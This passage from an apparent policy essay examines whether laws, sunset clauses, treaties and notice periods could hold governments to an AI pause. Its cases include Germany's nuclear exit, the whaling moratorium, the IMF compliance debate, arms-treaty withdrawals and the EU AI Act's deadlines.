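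Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) replied directly to Posner and Vermeule in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. Defenders of the traditional rule against entrenchment argue that the Constitution, as originally understood, gives each Congress the same power to legislate. They also fear that a party expecting to lose the next election could pass its programme by one vote and require two-thirds of the legislature to undo it. Posner and Vermeule's comparison of entrenchment with debt doesn't fully answer this, because debt leaves the next legislature poorer but still free to choose its policies.

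Levinson and Sachs (2015) find the line between formal entrenchment and its informal equivalents hard to justify. A party can also protect its policies by redrawing electoral districts, or by moving decisions to courts, agencies and international bodies. By that standard, an independent AI agency and an AI treaty are both lawful forms of entrenchment.

For an AI slowdown, the fear of abuse seems to matter more. If ordinary majorities could entrench laws, a majority that wanted fast development could entrench a ban on pausing, and it might do so before supporters of a slowdown acted.

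### Britain's fixed-term parliaments

The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 took the choice of election date away from the prime minister. It set elections five years apart and allowed an early one only if two-thirds of all MPs voted for it, or if the government lost a confidence vote and nobody could form another government within 14 days.

In April 2017 Theresa May asked for an early election under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, and MPs agreed by 522 votes to 13. In 2019 Boris Johnson, who had no majority, asked three times and failed. On his last attempt, on 28 October, he got 299 votes and needed 434, two-thirds of the Commons. The next day the Commons passed a short bill that set an election for 12 December regardless of the Act. It needed only a simple majority, but Labour had changed its position overnight and the bill got 438 votes, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement. Parliament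 repealed the Act in 2022.

The two-thirds clause did prevent an early election for about eight weeks, even though the prime minister badly wanted one, because the opposition parties had the votes to block both the motion and a bill. A similar clause in an AI law could restrain a government that had lost control of the legislature, but not one with a majority.

### What a sunset clause makes easy

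A sunset clause takes effect if the legislature does nothing, so it needs no protection from repeal. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that a significant share of Congress's work consists of laws that expire on a set date unless renewed. He favours such laws for newly recognised risks because they let legislators act early and decide again when they know more.

Whether this helps an AI slowdown depends on whether the restriction or the permission expires. Suppose passing any law takes 1 unit of time and political effort, and the pause is the one from the earlier example, with a loss of 10 now and a benefit of 15 later. If the law imposing the pause has expired, the government renews it only if 15β − 10 is greater than 1, so β must be above 0.73. If the law permitting large training runs has expired, the pause goes ahead unless avoiding it is worth more than 1 to the government,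 so a β of 0.6 is enough. A government with a β of 0.5 would still renew the permission, because avoiding the pause is worth 2.5 to it.

Kysar (2011) disputes the benefits that Gersen describes, arguing that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* adds that whether a temporary law is renewed depends less on the law itself than on the permanent policy that returns when it expires, and on whether key legislators can accept that policy.

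Letting a permission expire would not slow AI development in most places, because training a large AI model is already legal there without special permission. For expiry to restrict training, the legislature would first have to pass a permanent ban and then a temporary exemption from it, and a later majority could repeal the ban.

### The assault weapons ban

In 1994 Congress banned the sale and manufacture of certain semi-automatic rifles and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Weapons that people already owned were exempt. The ban passed the House by two votes, and its sponsors had accepted a ten-year sunset to win support.

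The House voted 239–173 to repeal the assault weapons ban in March 1996, after Republicans had taken control. The Senate never took up the repeal, and President Clinton would have vetoed it. By 2004 opponents no longer needed to pass a repeal, because the ban would expire that September unless Congress extended it. The Senate voted 52–47 to add a ten-year extension to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but then rejected the bill. House leaders held no vote on an extension, and the ban expired, even though President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension and about two-thirds of Americans favoured one in polls.

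Congress has never restored the ban, although the House narrowly voted to do so in 2022. Opponents failed to repeal the ban in 1996, but eight years later they only had to block its renewal. Without the sunset clause, though, Congress might never have passed the ban. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can still influence people's behaviour after it expires. An AI pause might have this effect if developers kept the safety practices they had adopted during it.

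### The 2001 and 2003 tax cuts

The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were temporary for a different reason. Republicans passed them under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but makes it hard to add to deficits beyond the period the budget covers. Most of the cuts were due to end after 2010.

As the expiry date approached, President Obama wanted to keep the tax cuts for most households and let them lapse for the richest. Neither party wanted everyone's taxes to rise during a weak recovery, so in December 2010 they extended all the cuts for two years. In January 2013 Congress made them permanent for individuals earning up to $400,000 and let the top rate rise. The sunset gave Obama leverage because all the cuts would have ended without a new law. He used it to get a tax rise that the Republican House was unlikely to pass otherwise.

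Still, most of the temporary cuts became permanent. In 2025, Congress also made permanent most of the individual tax cuts of 2017, which were due to expire that year. Developers would be similarly motivated to seek renewal of a temporary permission to train large AI models. They would have built data centres on the assumption that Congress would renew it, and could argue that refusing would waste the investment.

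### Surveillance powers under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the case here that most resembles an expiring permission. It lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the agencies sometimes collect Americans' messages too. Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

The latest attempt to renew Section 702 failed. In April 2026 House leaders tried a five-year extension and then the 18-month one that Trump wanted, but about 20 Republicans and most Democrats blocked both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). Congress passed a stopgap instead. On 29 April the House approved a renewal to 2029, with monthly reviews of FBI searches for Americans' data and criminal penalties for knowing violations. On 5 June the Senate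 voted 47–52 against considering it, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

By then the deadline was 12 June, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House voted 218–198 against a last attempt to extend the power to 2 July, and it lapsed for the first time. The immediate reason given in Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination* had little to do with the law itself. Congress had been close to a three-year renewal until Trump said he would put Bill Pulte, a political ally with no intelligence experience, in charge of national intelligence.

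The lapse has so far had little practical effect. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, who became intelligence director after the lapse, testified in November that the volume of foreign communications collected had not fallen substantially. An expiring AI permission would need to avoid this gap, because if licences issued on the last day were valid for a year, developers would apply before the deadline and the pause would start a year late.

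In November Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups objected in a letter covered by Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. They wanted an open debate on reforms, including a warrant requirement for searching Americans' messages. Attaching the renewal to the defence bill would defeat much of the purpose of the sunset, just as waivers added to urgent laws defeated pay-as-you-go.

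### Germany's nuclear exit

A moratorium on a technology resembles an AI pause more closely than a tax or surveillance law does. Germany changed the timetable for its nuclear exit three times in twenty years.

| Year | Decision | Expected end of nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Social Democrats and Greens ban new reactors and limit how much more electricity existing ones may generate | About 2022 |
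| 2010 | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats extend reactor lifetimes by an average of 12 years | About 2036 |
| 2011 | The same coalition sets a closing date for each reactor after the Fukushima accident | End of 2022 |
| 2022 | Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats keep the last three reactors running through the winter | 15 April 2023 |

Germany's 2002 nuclear phase-out law gave each reactor an allowance of electricity to generate rather than a closing date, so an operator could postpone closure by generating less. The utility EnBW ran its Neckarwestheim 1 reactor at reduced output, which kept it open past the 2009 election. Only two reactors had closed under the law when the new government extended the others' lifetimes. If an AI law gave each developer a fixed total of computing power, a developer could similarly save some of its allowance until a friendlier government took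 office.

The 2010 extension shows that an ordinary majority could override the exit. Fukushima and the public reaction to it, not the 2002 law, restored it a few months later. The fixed closure dates set in 2011 lasted much better. In 2022, with Russian gas supplies cut off, the Free Democrats wanted to run the remaining reactors for longer, while the Greens wanted to keep to the timetable. Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled on three and a half extra months, and the reactors then closed.

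By then, the plan had become difficult to abandon in practice because the operators had arranged fuel, staffing and safety reviews around a date they had known for eleven years. A known date could have the opposite effect on AI. Nuclear operators ran down their plants as closure approached, but AI developers facing a pause would have reason to buy chips and finish training runs beforehand, and they would still have the chips when the pause began.

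The 2011 law also exposed the state to compensation claims. The Constitutional Court largely upheld the exit but required compensation for some of the operators' losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about 2.4 billion euros. The allowances of 2002 had become close to property. If an AI law gave developers licences for a fixed number of years, a later government might have to compensate them for a pause that began before the licences expired.

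### California's condition

California's 1976 moratorium on new nuclear fission plants has no end date. It lasts until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that the state had an economic reason for it. The United States still has no permanent disposal site for this waste, so the ban remains in force after 50 years.

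In 2026 a California bill, AB 2647, would have exempted reactors from the state's moratorium on new nuclear plants if the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed their design. Its backers reduced it to a study days before a committee hearing, according to Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026). The legislature passed the study bill in August, and Newsroom America reported at the end of September that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it. The state's energy commission will examine whether advanced reactors could help California reach its 2045 clean energy goal at a reasonable cost.

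California has been much less firm about closing its last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, than about its ban on new reactors, which does not cover the plant. Diablo Canyon was due to close by the end of 2025, but the legislature extended its life to 2030. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that the plant's federal licence now runs to 2045, although state lawmakers would have to agree to let it operate past 2030. Baustin (2026), in *Local officials push Sacramento to extend nuclear power plant operations*, reports that local officials are already asking them to do so.

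California has therefore kept its condition on new reactors for half a century but missed its date for closing Diablo Canyon. The closure was harder to carry out because the plant produces more than 8 per cent of the electricity generated in the state, so shutting it would immediately reduce supply, while refusing a reactor that nobody has built takes nothing away from anyone. On this evidence, a limit on AI models larger than any yet trained should be easier to keep than an order to switch off models that people already use.

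New Jersey had a similar waste condition on new nuclear plants from the 1970s. FOX 5 NY's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants* reports that the state repealed it by ordinary law in April 2026. Lawmakers called it "an obsolete and artificial barrier". Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia had repealed theirs in the previous ten years, and none of the five states waited for a disposal site.

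### A date or a condition

Fixed dates and conditions fail in different ways. A date does not change with the danger, and Germany's, set eleven years ahead, fell in the middle of an energy crisis that nobody had planned for. A condition can be tied to the danger. California's also depended on the federal government, which the state could not hurry, so state politicians who wanted to end the ban early could do so only by changing the law.

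But the waste condition covered only one of the reasons that matter. Californian lawmakers now worry less about spent fuel and more about clean electricity, Penn writes, while opponents of new reactors answer that the country is "hardly any closer" to solving the waste problem than in 1976. Both sides can be right. A pause on AI "until alignment is solved" could have the same problem. Researchers might never agree that the condition had been met, and legislators who found other reasons to resume would repeal the pause without settling the question. A pause could instead end on a set date unless an independent body found that the condition was still unmet. This would limit that risk, but the body would need protection from the government.

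### Reforms that create their own defenders

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happens to reforms after they pass. Reforms that benefit the public at large often have scattered supporters and organised opponents, and the opponents can return once public attention moves on. He argues that reforms last when they break up the old coalition and lead people to make investments they would lose if the reforms were reversed.

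Airline deregulation is one of Patashnik's examples of successful reform. After Congress freed fares and routes in 1978, new airlines entered, old ones rebuilt their networks, and Congress abolished the agency that had regulated them. The 1996 farm law was meant to phase out subsidies tied to crop prices, but it left the farm lobby intact. When prices fell, Congress voted emergency payments, and in 2002 it restored price-linked support. In Patashnik's account, the reform creates its own defenders, whereas the financiers in Posen's account already wanted low inflation before they had an independent central bank to defend.

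This fits the German exit fairly well. Municipal utilities that had invested in their own power stations, expecting nuclear plants to close, objected to the 2010 extension. After 2011 the nuclear operators adapted too. They took the compensation, started dismantling their plants, and have shown little interest in restarting them. The American weapons ban created no comparable group, because gun makers redesigned their rifles to comply but had nothing to lose when the ban ended.

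Support can also come from the public. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) discusses William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's theory that some statutes, such as those won by successful social movements, become almost as hard to undo as constitutional provisions. This takes years, so an AI pause of a few months would end long before its statute could become entrenched in this way.

A pause of that length would also give few people time to develop a stake in keeping it. A permanent licensing system might do better, because it would create business for firms that test, audit and insure AI models, and those firms would have a reason to resist repeal. But they would earn money from each model they examined, so they would probably defend the tests more readily than a halt to new models.

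## Treaty compliance and treaty withdrawal

Only people at home can hold a government to account for repealing its own law, but other governments may also respond if it abandons a treaty. Research generally finds that states comply with the treaties they sign. However, governments may choose to sign treaties they would have obeyed anyway, so this finding may not show that a treaty would hold them to an AI slowdown.

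### A promise about foreign currency

Political scientists have debated this problem most carefully in the case of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and similar transactions. A government short of foreign currency will be tempted to ration it. Members can delay acceptance indefinitely, and about half took more than 31 years, but they cannot revoke it. The IMF gives no direct reward for accepting and seldom punishes a breach.

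Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, treats accepting the obligation not to restrict payments as a commitment device. A government accepts it so that rationing currency later would damage its reputation with investors. Using data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, she estimates how likely a country was to restrict payments in a given year, controlling for economic growth, trade shocks, IMF loans and the time since its last restrictions. For two otherwise identical countries, the probability is 87 per cent without the obligation and 69 per cent with it. The gap peaks at 27 percentage points two years after a country lifts its restrictions and almost disappears after six. Simmons suggests that by then officials have dismantled the system for rationing currency and businesses have adapted to its absence.

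Countries that had accepted Article VIII still breached it by restricting payments in about a quarter of the years observed, and they were much more likely to do so when others in their region did. Simmons's explanation is that investors find it hard to punish many offenders at once and may take widespread breaches as a sign of unusually bad times. Members of an AI treaty might likewise find it easier to break its limits once another member had done so.

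### Did the Fund choose the members who would comply?

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, points out that the IMF usually urged a country to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the last four years before accepting. In those years they behaved just like countries already bound.

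Controlling for measurable differences between countries does not fully solve this, because nobody can directly measure how strongly a government believes in open markets. Von Stein therefore estimates three equations together. One predicts whether a country accepts the obligation, and the other two predict whether it restricts payments, one for countries that have accepted and one for countries that have not. For countries that had accepted, the unexplained parts of the acceptance and restriction equations have a correlation of −0.53. This means that the unmeasured qualities that led a country to accept also made it less likely to restrict payments.

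After correcting for this, von Stein estimates that the obligation reduces the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifts them, and has almost no effect from the second year on. In her view, the treaty mainly screens countries, because joining takes enough effort to keep out governments that don't intend to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that sincerely intends to comply may later be tempted to break its commitment, and the treaty can then keep it in compliance. They add that countries may have lifted their restrictions early in preparation for joining. If so, the treaty caused some of the change that von Stein attributes to selection.

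They also found that one variable in von Stein's first equation takes the value 1 only for countries that have already accepted, so it predicts acceptance perfectly, and a model of this type then has no valid solution. Apart from that problem, when they ran her model without the correction for selection, the effect rose only from 13 points to 16. Most of the gap between her estimate and Simmons's came from other choices, especially how each model handles the time since the last restrictions.

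Their own method was to try to match 66 countries that accepted Article VIII with similar countries in periods when those countries had not accepted it. Each pair had to have the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and be similar in factors such as growth, trade and openness to foreign capital, which they used as a sign of political will. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 had a close enough match.

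| Estimate | Fall in the probability of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simmons, typical case | 18 points |
| Simmons, peak, two years after lifting restrictions | 27 points |
| Von Stein, first year after lifting restrictions | 13 points |
| Von Stein, later years | Almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, year of acceptance | 18 points (−1 to 36) |
| Simmons and Hopkins, following year | 24 points (4 to 43) |

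The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and they include von Stein's 13 points. Matching also cannot rule out unmeasured differences between the pairs, which was her original concern. I don't think either side has settled the dispute, but both find some effect soon after a country changes its policy, and neither finds one that lasts for many years.

A treaty that only screens out insincere governments could still help slow AI development. A government loses less by pausing if its rivals pause too, and if joining were hard enough to deter insincere governments, each member would have more reason to expect the others to pause. However, the treaty would not restrain a government that later changed its mind.

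### What 224 evaluations found

The IMF case may be a favourable one. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. They found that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Trade and finance treaties were the exception, and Article VIII belongs to that group.

Treaties with enforcement mechanisms also did better. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that adding such mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective. That is plausible, but governments may agree to enforcement only where they already expect to comply. Legal mechanisms may not be the main reason treaties succeed, either. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a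 comment in a health policy journal, interprets Hoffman and colleagues as saying that successful treaties work through socialisation and norms as well as long-term legal mechanisms.

A finding of no effect can also mean either that members ignored the treaty or that they complied with it while non-members behaved the same way. A treaty that members ignore is useless to a government that wants to bind itself to an AI pause, but one that requires too little may only need stronger terms.

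### Easy promises and deep ones

In the early 1990s, some scholars argued that treaties need little enforcement because states usually comply without being punished. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that most treaties require states to depart only modestly from what they would have done anyway. They compared this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it has chosen easy music.

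They define the depth of cooperation as the size of this departure. In their model, two countries would each set tariffs at 100 per cent without an agreement, and either can punish a breach by returning to high tariffs for a time. As the tariff cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. A cut of 5 per cent needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent between patient governments, which value the next period at 95 per cent of the current one. Governments with present bias would sustain smaller cuts, because the punishment comes after the gain from cheating.

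So a treaty that capped AI training runs at twice the size anyone was planning might have perfect compliance for years. The histories below are more useful than compliance rates, because in several of them a member clearly wanted to do what the treaty prohibited.

### The pause on commercial whaling

The whaling moratorium is probably the closest thing to an international pause on an industry. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season and to review the decision by 1990. It has never lifted the moratorium, because raising a limit above zero takes three-quarters of the votes. Supporters therefore needed a large majority to adopt the pause, but a minority has been able to maintain it since.

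The whaling convention also lets a member exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. Norway objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling, so the moratorium never applied to it. Norway suspended commercial whaling for a few years anyway, but resumed in 1993 and has usually caught several hundred minke whales a year since. The United States threatened trade sanctions in 1993 but imposed none.

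Japan objected as well, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters. Within a few years American boats had taken over those fisheries, and the threat was no longer effective. Japan then hunted whales under a clause that allows catches for scientific research, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan stopped for a season and started again under a new programme. In 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan then gave notice of withdrawal, left in mid-2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, although only in its own waters.

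The moratorium changed Japan's behaviour for more than 30 years. Japan caught far fewer whales than before and eventually gave up the Antarctic hunt, but for much of that time it kept whaling under the research clause. An AI treaty that exempted safety research from a computing cap would need someone other than the developer's own government to decide what counts as safety research.

### Mining in Antarctica

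In 1989, Australia and France turned against a convention that governments had negotiated to regulate mining in Antarctica. Two years later, the parties agreed to ban mining instead, and the ban took effect in 1998. It has no end date, although people often say it expires in 2048. From that year, any member with voting rights can demand a conference to review the ban, but it stays in force until a binding set of rules for mining replaces it. If the conference adopts a change that has not taken effect within three years, a member can announce its withdrawal, which takes effect two years later.

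Nobody has broken the ban on mining in Antarctica, but it hasn't been tested as a commitment device, because mining there would be extremely expensive and the same minerals are available elsewhere. Like California's moratorium on new reactors, the ban was easy to adopt because it prohibited something no one was about to do. Still, if Antarctic mining ever becomes profitable, the countries that want it will face a ban that is decades old and slow to undo, whereas the 1988 minerals convention would have given them a procedure for granting permits. This is the best argument for limiting an AI capability before anyone has built it.

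### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and required members to stop trading these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out risked losing its supplies and its export markets. South Korea, which had been expanding its own production, joined in 1992. All UN members have since joined and none has left, although any could leave on a year's notice.

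Members can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which binds everyone without a new round of ratification. They originally planned to halve the use of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by the end of the century, but by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996. This avoided some of the difficulty that Downs and colleagues describe, because governments joined a fairly shallow treaty that later became deep.

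Russia missed the Protocol's 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and paid to close the factories that made them, and production ended in 2000. A secret breach took longer to stop. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell again.

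Ozone was in some ways an easier problem for a treaty than AI. Substitutes for CFCs were available at a moderate price, and the largest producer, DuPont, came to support a phase-out. AI developers have no substitute for frontier models that would let them stop training without falling behind. But the ozone treaty's trade measures do address the racing problem, because they make it costly for countries to stay outside the treaty. Harstad and Kessler's treaty model leaves this problem out. An AI treaty could try similar measures with advanced chips, since they come from only a few suppliers.

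### How treaties let members leave

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, calls withdrawal clauses pervasive and notes that lawyers and political scientists had largely ignored them. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally lets a party leave only if all the parties consent, unless they meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

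Governments seldom use the withdrawal clauses in large security treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys several of these treaties. None of the 189 members of the Biological Weapons Convention has left it, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, a country can stay in a treaty without complying with it. In 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated the biological weapons ban.

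Arms control treaties typically allow a member to leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member decides for itself whether this has happened, so it has to explain its withdrawal more than justify it. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, while the Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year and did not let anyone give notice until it had been in force for three years. Koremenos and Nau (2010) compared 86 agreements. According to Finke, a notice period of four months would be at the 28th percentile on their figures, so most of them require longer.

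A long notice period for withdrawal makes a treaty more binding but can discourage countries from joining. Koremenos and Nau discuss the terms of withdrawal partly as an incentive to join. A government that is unsure how dangerous AI will turn out to be may sign only if it can withdraw.

Domestic law can make leaving a treaty easier than joining one. In the United States, the president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites, but the Trump administration gave notice in 2020 without waiting. A treaty can therefore be a weaker commitment than an ordinary statute, which a president cannot repeal alone.

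### Exits from arms treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building national defences against each other's nuclear missiles. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the country from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Work on missile silos in Alaska began within days of the treaty's end in June 2002. Russia responded by abandoning another arms agreement, START II, but this did the United States little harm because START II had never taken effect.

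Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States stayed in the treaty. The Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, citing the Russian missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such weapons. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile with a range that the treaty had banned.

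New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended without either country withdrawing. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits on warheads. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor in force. Its fixed term worked like a sunset clause, so a government that no longer wanted the limits could let the treaty expire instead of withdrawing.

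Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they would leave the 1997 landmine convention. Finland followed in July and Poland in August, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. All five border Russia and said that its invasion of Ukraine had changed their security situation. The convention requires six months' notice, and a country at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not lawfully leave, and in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

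### Canada and Kyoto

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to reduce its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 to 6 per cent below the 1990 level. Its governments did little to achieve this, and by 2009 emissions were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level. In 2007 the opposition parties passed a law requiring the Conservative government to prepare a plan for compliance, but the courts declined to enforce it.

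In December 2011 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would leave the Kyoto Protocol. He said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on emission credits from other countries. The Protocol required a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the period Canada's target covered. Canada had therefore left before the remaining members assessed whether targets had been met.

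Canada seems to have put off cutting its emissions before it withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. The government that ratified the Protocol set a target that its successors would have to meet, and it faced no consequences when emissions kept rising. Canada was already failing to meet the target when it withdrew. An AI treaty that limited average computing power over five years would encourage the same delay, and annual limits would reveal it sooner.

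### Security or cost

A withdrawal counts against a treaty as a commitment device mainly when circumstances had changed little since the government joined. It therefore matters whether the government left because of new security conditions or because of the burden of complying.

| Exit | Reason the government gave | What else had changed | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 2002 | New missile and terrorist threats | President and party | Unclear |
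| INF Treaty, 2019 | Russian breach | President and party | Unclear |
| New START, 2026 | No formal exit | War in Ukraine | Unclear |
| Landmine convention, 2025–2026 | Threat from Russia | Full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Security |
| Kyoto Protocol, 2012 | Cost, and large emitters without targets | Governing party | Cost |
| Whaling convention, 2019 | No prospect of commercial whaling | Little | Neither |

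Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol is the clearest case of a country leaving a treaty because of cost. Its government also complained that the Protocol did not bind the United States or limit China's emissions, but both facts were known when Canada ratified. The withdrawals from the landmine convention are the clearest cases of countries leaving for security reasons. Finland and Poland had joined as recently as 2012, when a large war in Europe seemed much less likely. But the convention was meant to stop countries from using mines even when they felt they needed them, and that was the situation in which these governments left.

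The American exits from the ABM and INF treaties are harder to classify, because each fits both a change of circumstances and a change of government. North Korea had fired a missile over Japan in 1998, and the attacks of September 2001 made new threats more vivid. But Bush had promised missile defences during his 2000 campaign, so he might have left the ABM Treaty without the attacks. In the INF case, the Obama administration faced much the same evidence about Russia and chose to stay. Public statements cannot separate the two explanations, because a government that wants to leave for any reason has an incentive to cite security.

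Japan withdrew because it had wanted to resume commercial whaling all along and no longer expected the commission to agree. Its withdrawal fits neither category, since the moratorium placed little burden on a country where few people still ate much whale meat, and no new threat had appeared.

As with the dismissals of central bank governors, the record omits governments that considered leaving but stayed because of the treaty. For AI, the mixed cases are probably the best guide, because a government that wanted to end a pause could almost always point to a rival's progress. Its own intelligence agencies would hold much of the evidence.

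### What a notice period buys

Suppose a treaty requires the pause from the earlier example every year, and a government must give one year's notice to leave. When the first pause is due, a government with a β of 0.5 wants to skip it, but giving notice would release it only from later pauses, each of which it still values at +2.5. So it has no reason to give notice, either then or a year later, when it faces the same choice. As long as the government obeys the treaty while a member, the notice period fully solves the problem of present bias.

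It does much less to prevent withdrawal after a real change of opinion. A new government that puts the benefit at 8 would value next year's pause at 0.5 × (8 − 10) = −1 and would give notice at once. An immediate reward for announcing the exit could also lead a government to leave. If three more pauses were due after the notice period, the first government would lose 7.5 by leaving, so the announcement would have to bring it more than that straight away, perhaps through a surge of investment in data centres. This fits the actual exits reasonably well, as most of them followed a change of government or a war.

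A notice period can only delay the exit of a government that has changed its mind, and how useful the delay is depends on what happens during it. When the United States first left the Paris Agreement, it had to wait three years before giving a year's notice, so its exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election. The winner, Joe Biden, brought the country back in within four months. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it negotiated with the United States during the three months' notice and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. It then accepted a freeze on its plutonium reactors that lasted until 2002. In January 2003 it declared that it would be out the next day, since it had already served all but one day of the notice. A treaty can prevent such a shortened notice by requiring a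 country that cancels its withdrawal to serve the full period if it later decides to leave.

The six-month notice periods in the ABM and INF treaties delayed the United States much less, because it was ready to build or test almost as soon as the treaties ended. Developers could likewise use an AI treaty's notice period to buy chips and prepare data, then start a large training run on the first day after withdrawal. The other members could also prepare, so a race could begin during the notice period that was meant to delay it.

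Finke suggests a four-month notice period for an AI agreement, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. This would give members time to react if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. But it would be too short to keep a government in a one-year pause, since a government that gave notice on the first day could leave with eight months remaining. A notice period of at least a year would cover the whole pause, provided that members also had to settle any penalties before they left. Otherwise a government could time its exit, as Canada did, to leave before its penalties were calculated.

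## How AI deadlines and pledges have fared so far

Governments and companies have seldom promised to restrain AI at a later date or once a condition is met. The date or condition has come near in only a few cases, far too few for statistics. None of the laws below would have made a developer stop training a frontier model, and one of the restraints was a company's pledge rather than a law.

| Restraint | Due | What happened | Who could change it |
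|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | August 2026 and August 2027 | Moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | EU legislature |
| Colorado's AI Act | February 2026 | Postponed, then replaced by a narrower law due in January 2027 | State legislature |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | If its models outran its safeguards | Dropped in February 2026 | Anthropic |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Began on time | EU legislature |
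| EU ban on "nudification" AI | December 2026 | Began on time | EU legislature |

### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its most extensive requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in machines. Providers have to document these systems, check the data used to train and test them, and make human oversight possible.

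Nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on 3 July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* reported that Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML were also pressing for a delay. A spokesman rejected the idea the next day at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). "There is no pause," he said, explaining that the deadlines were in the law.

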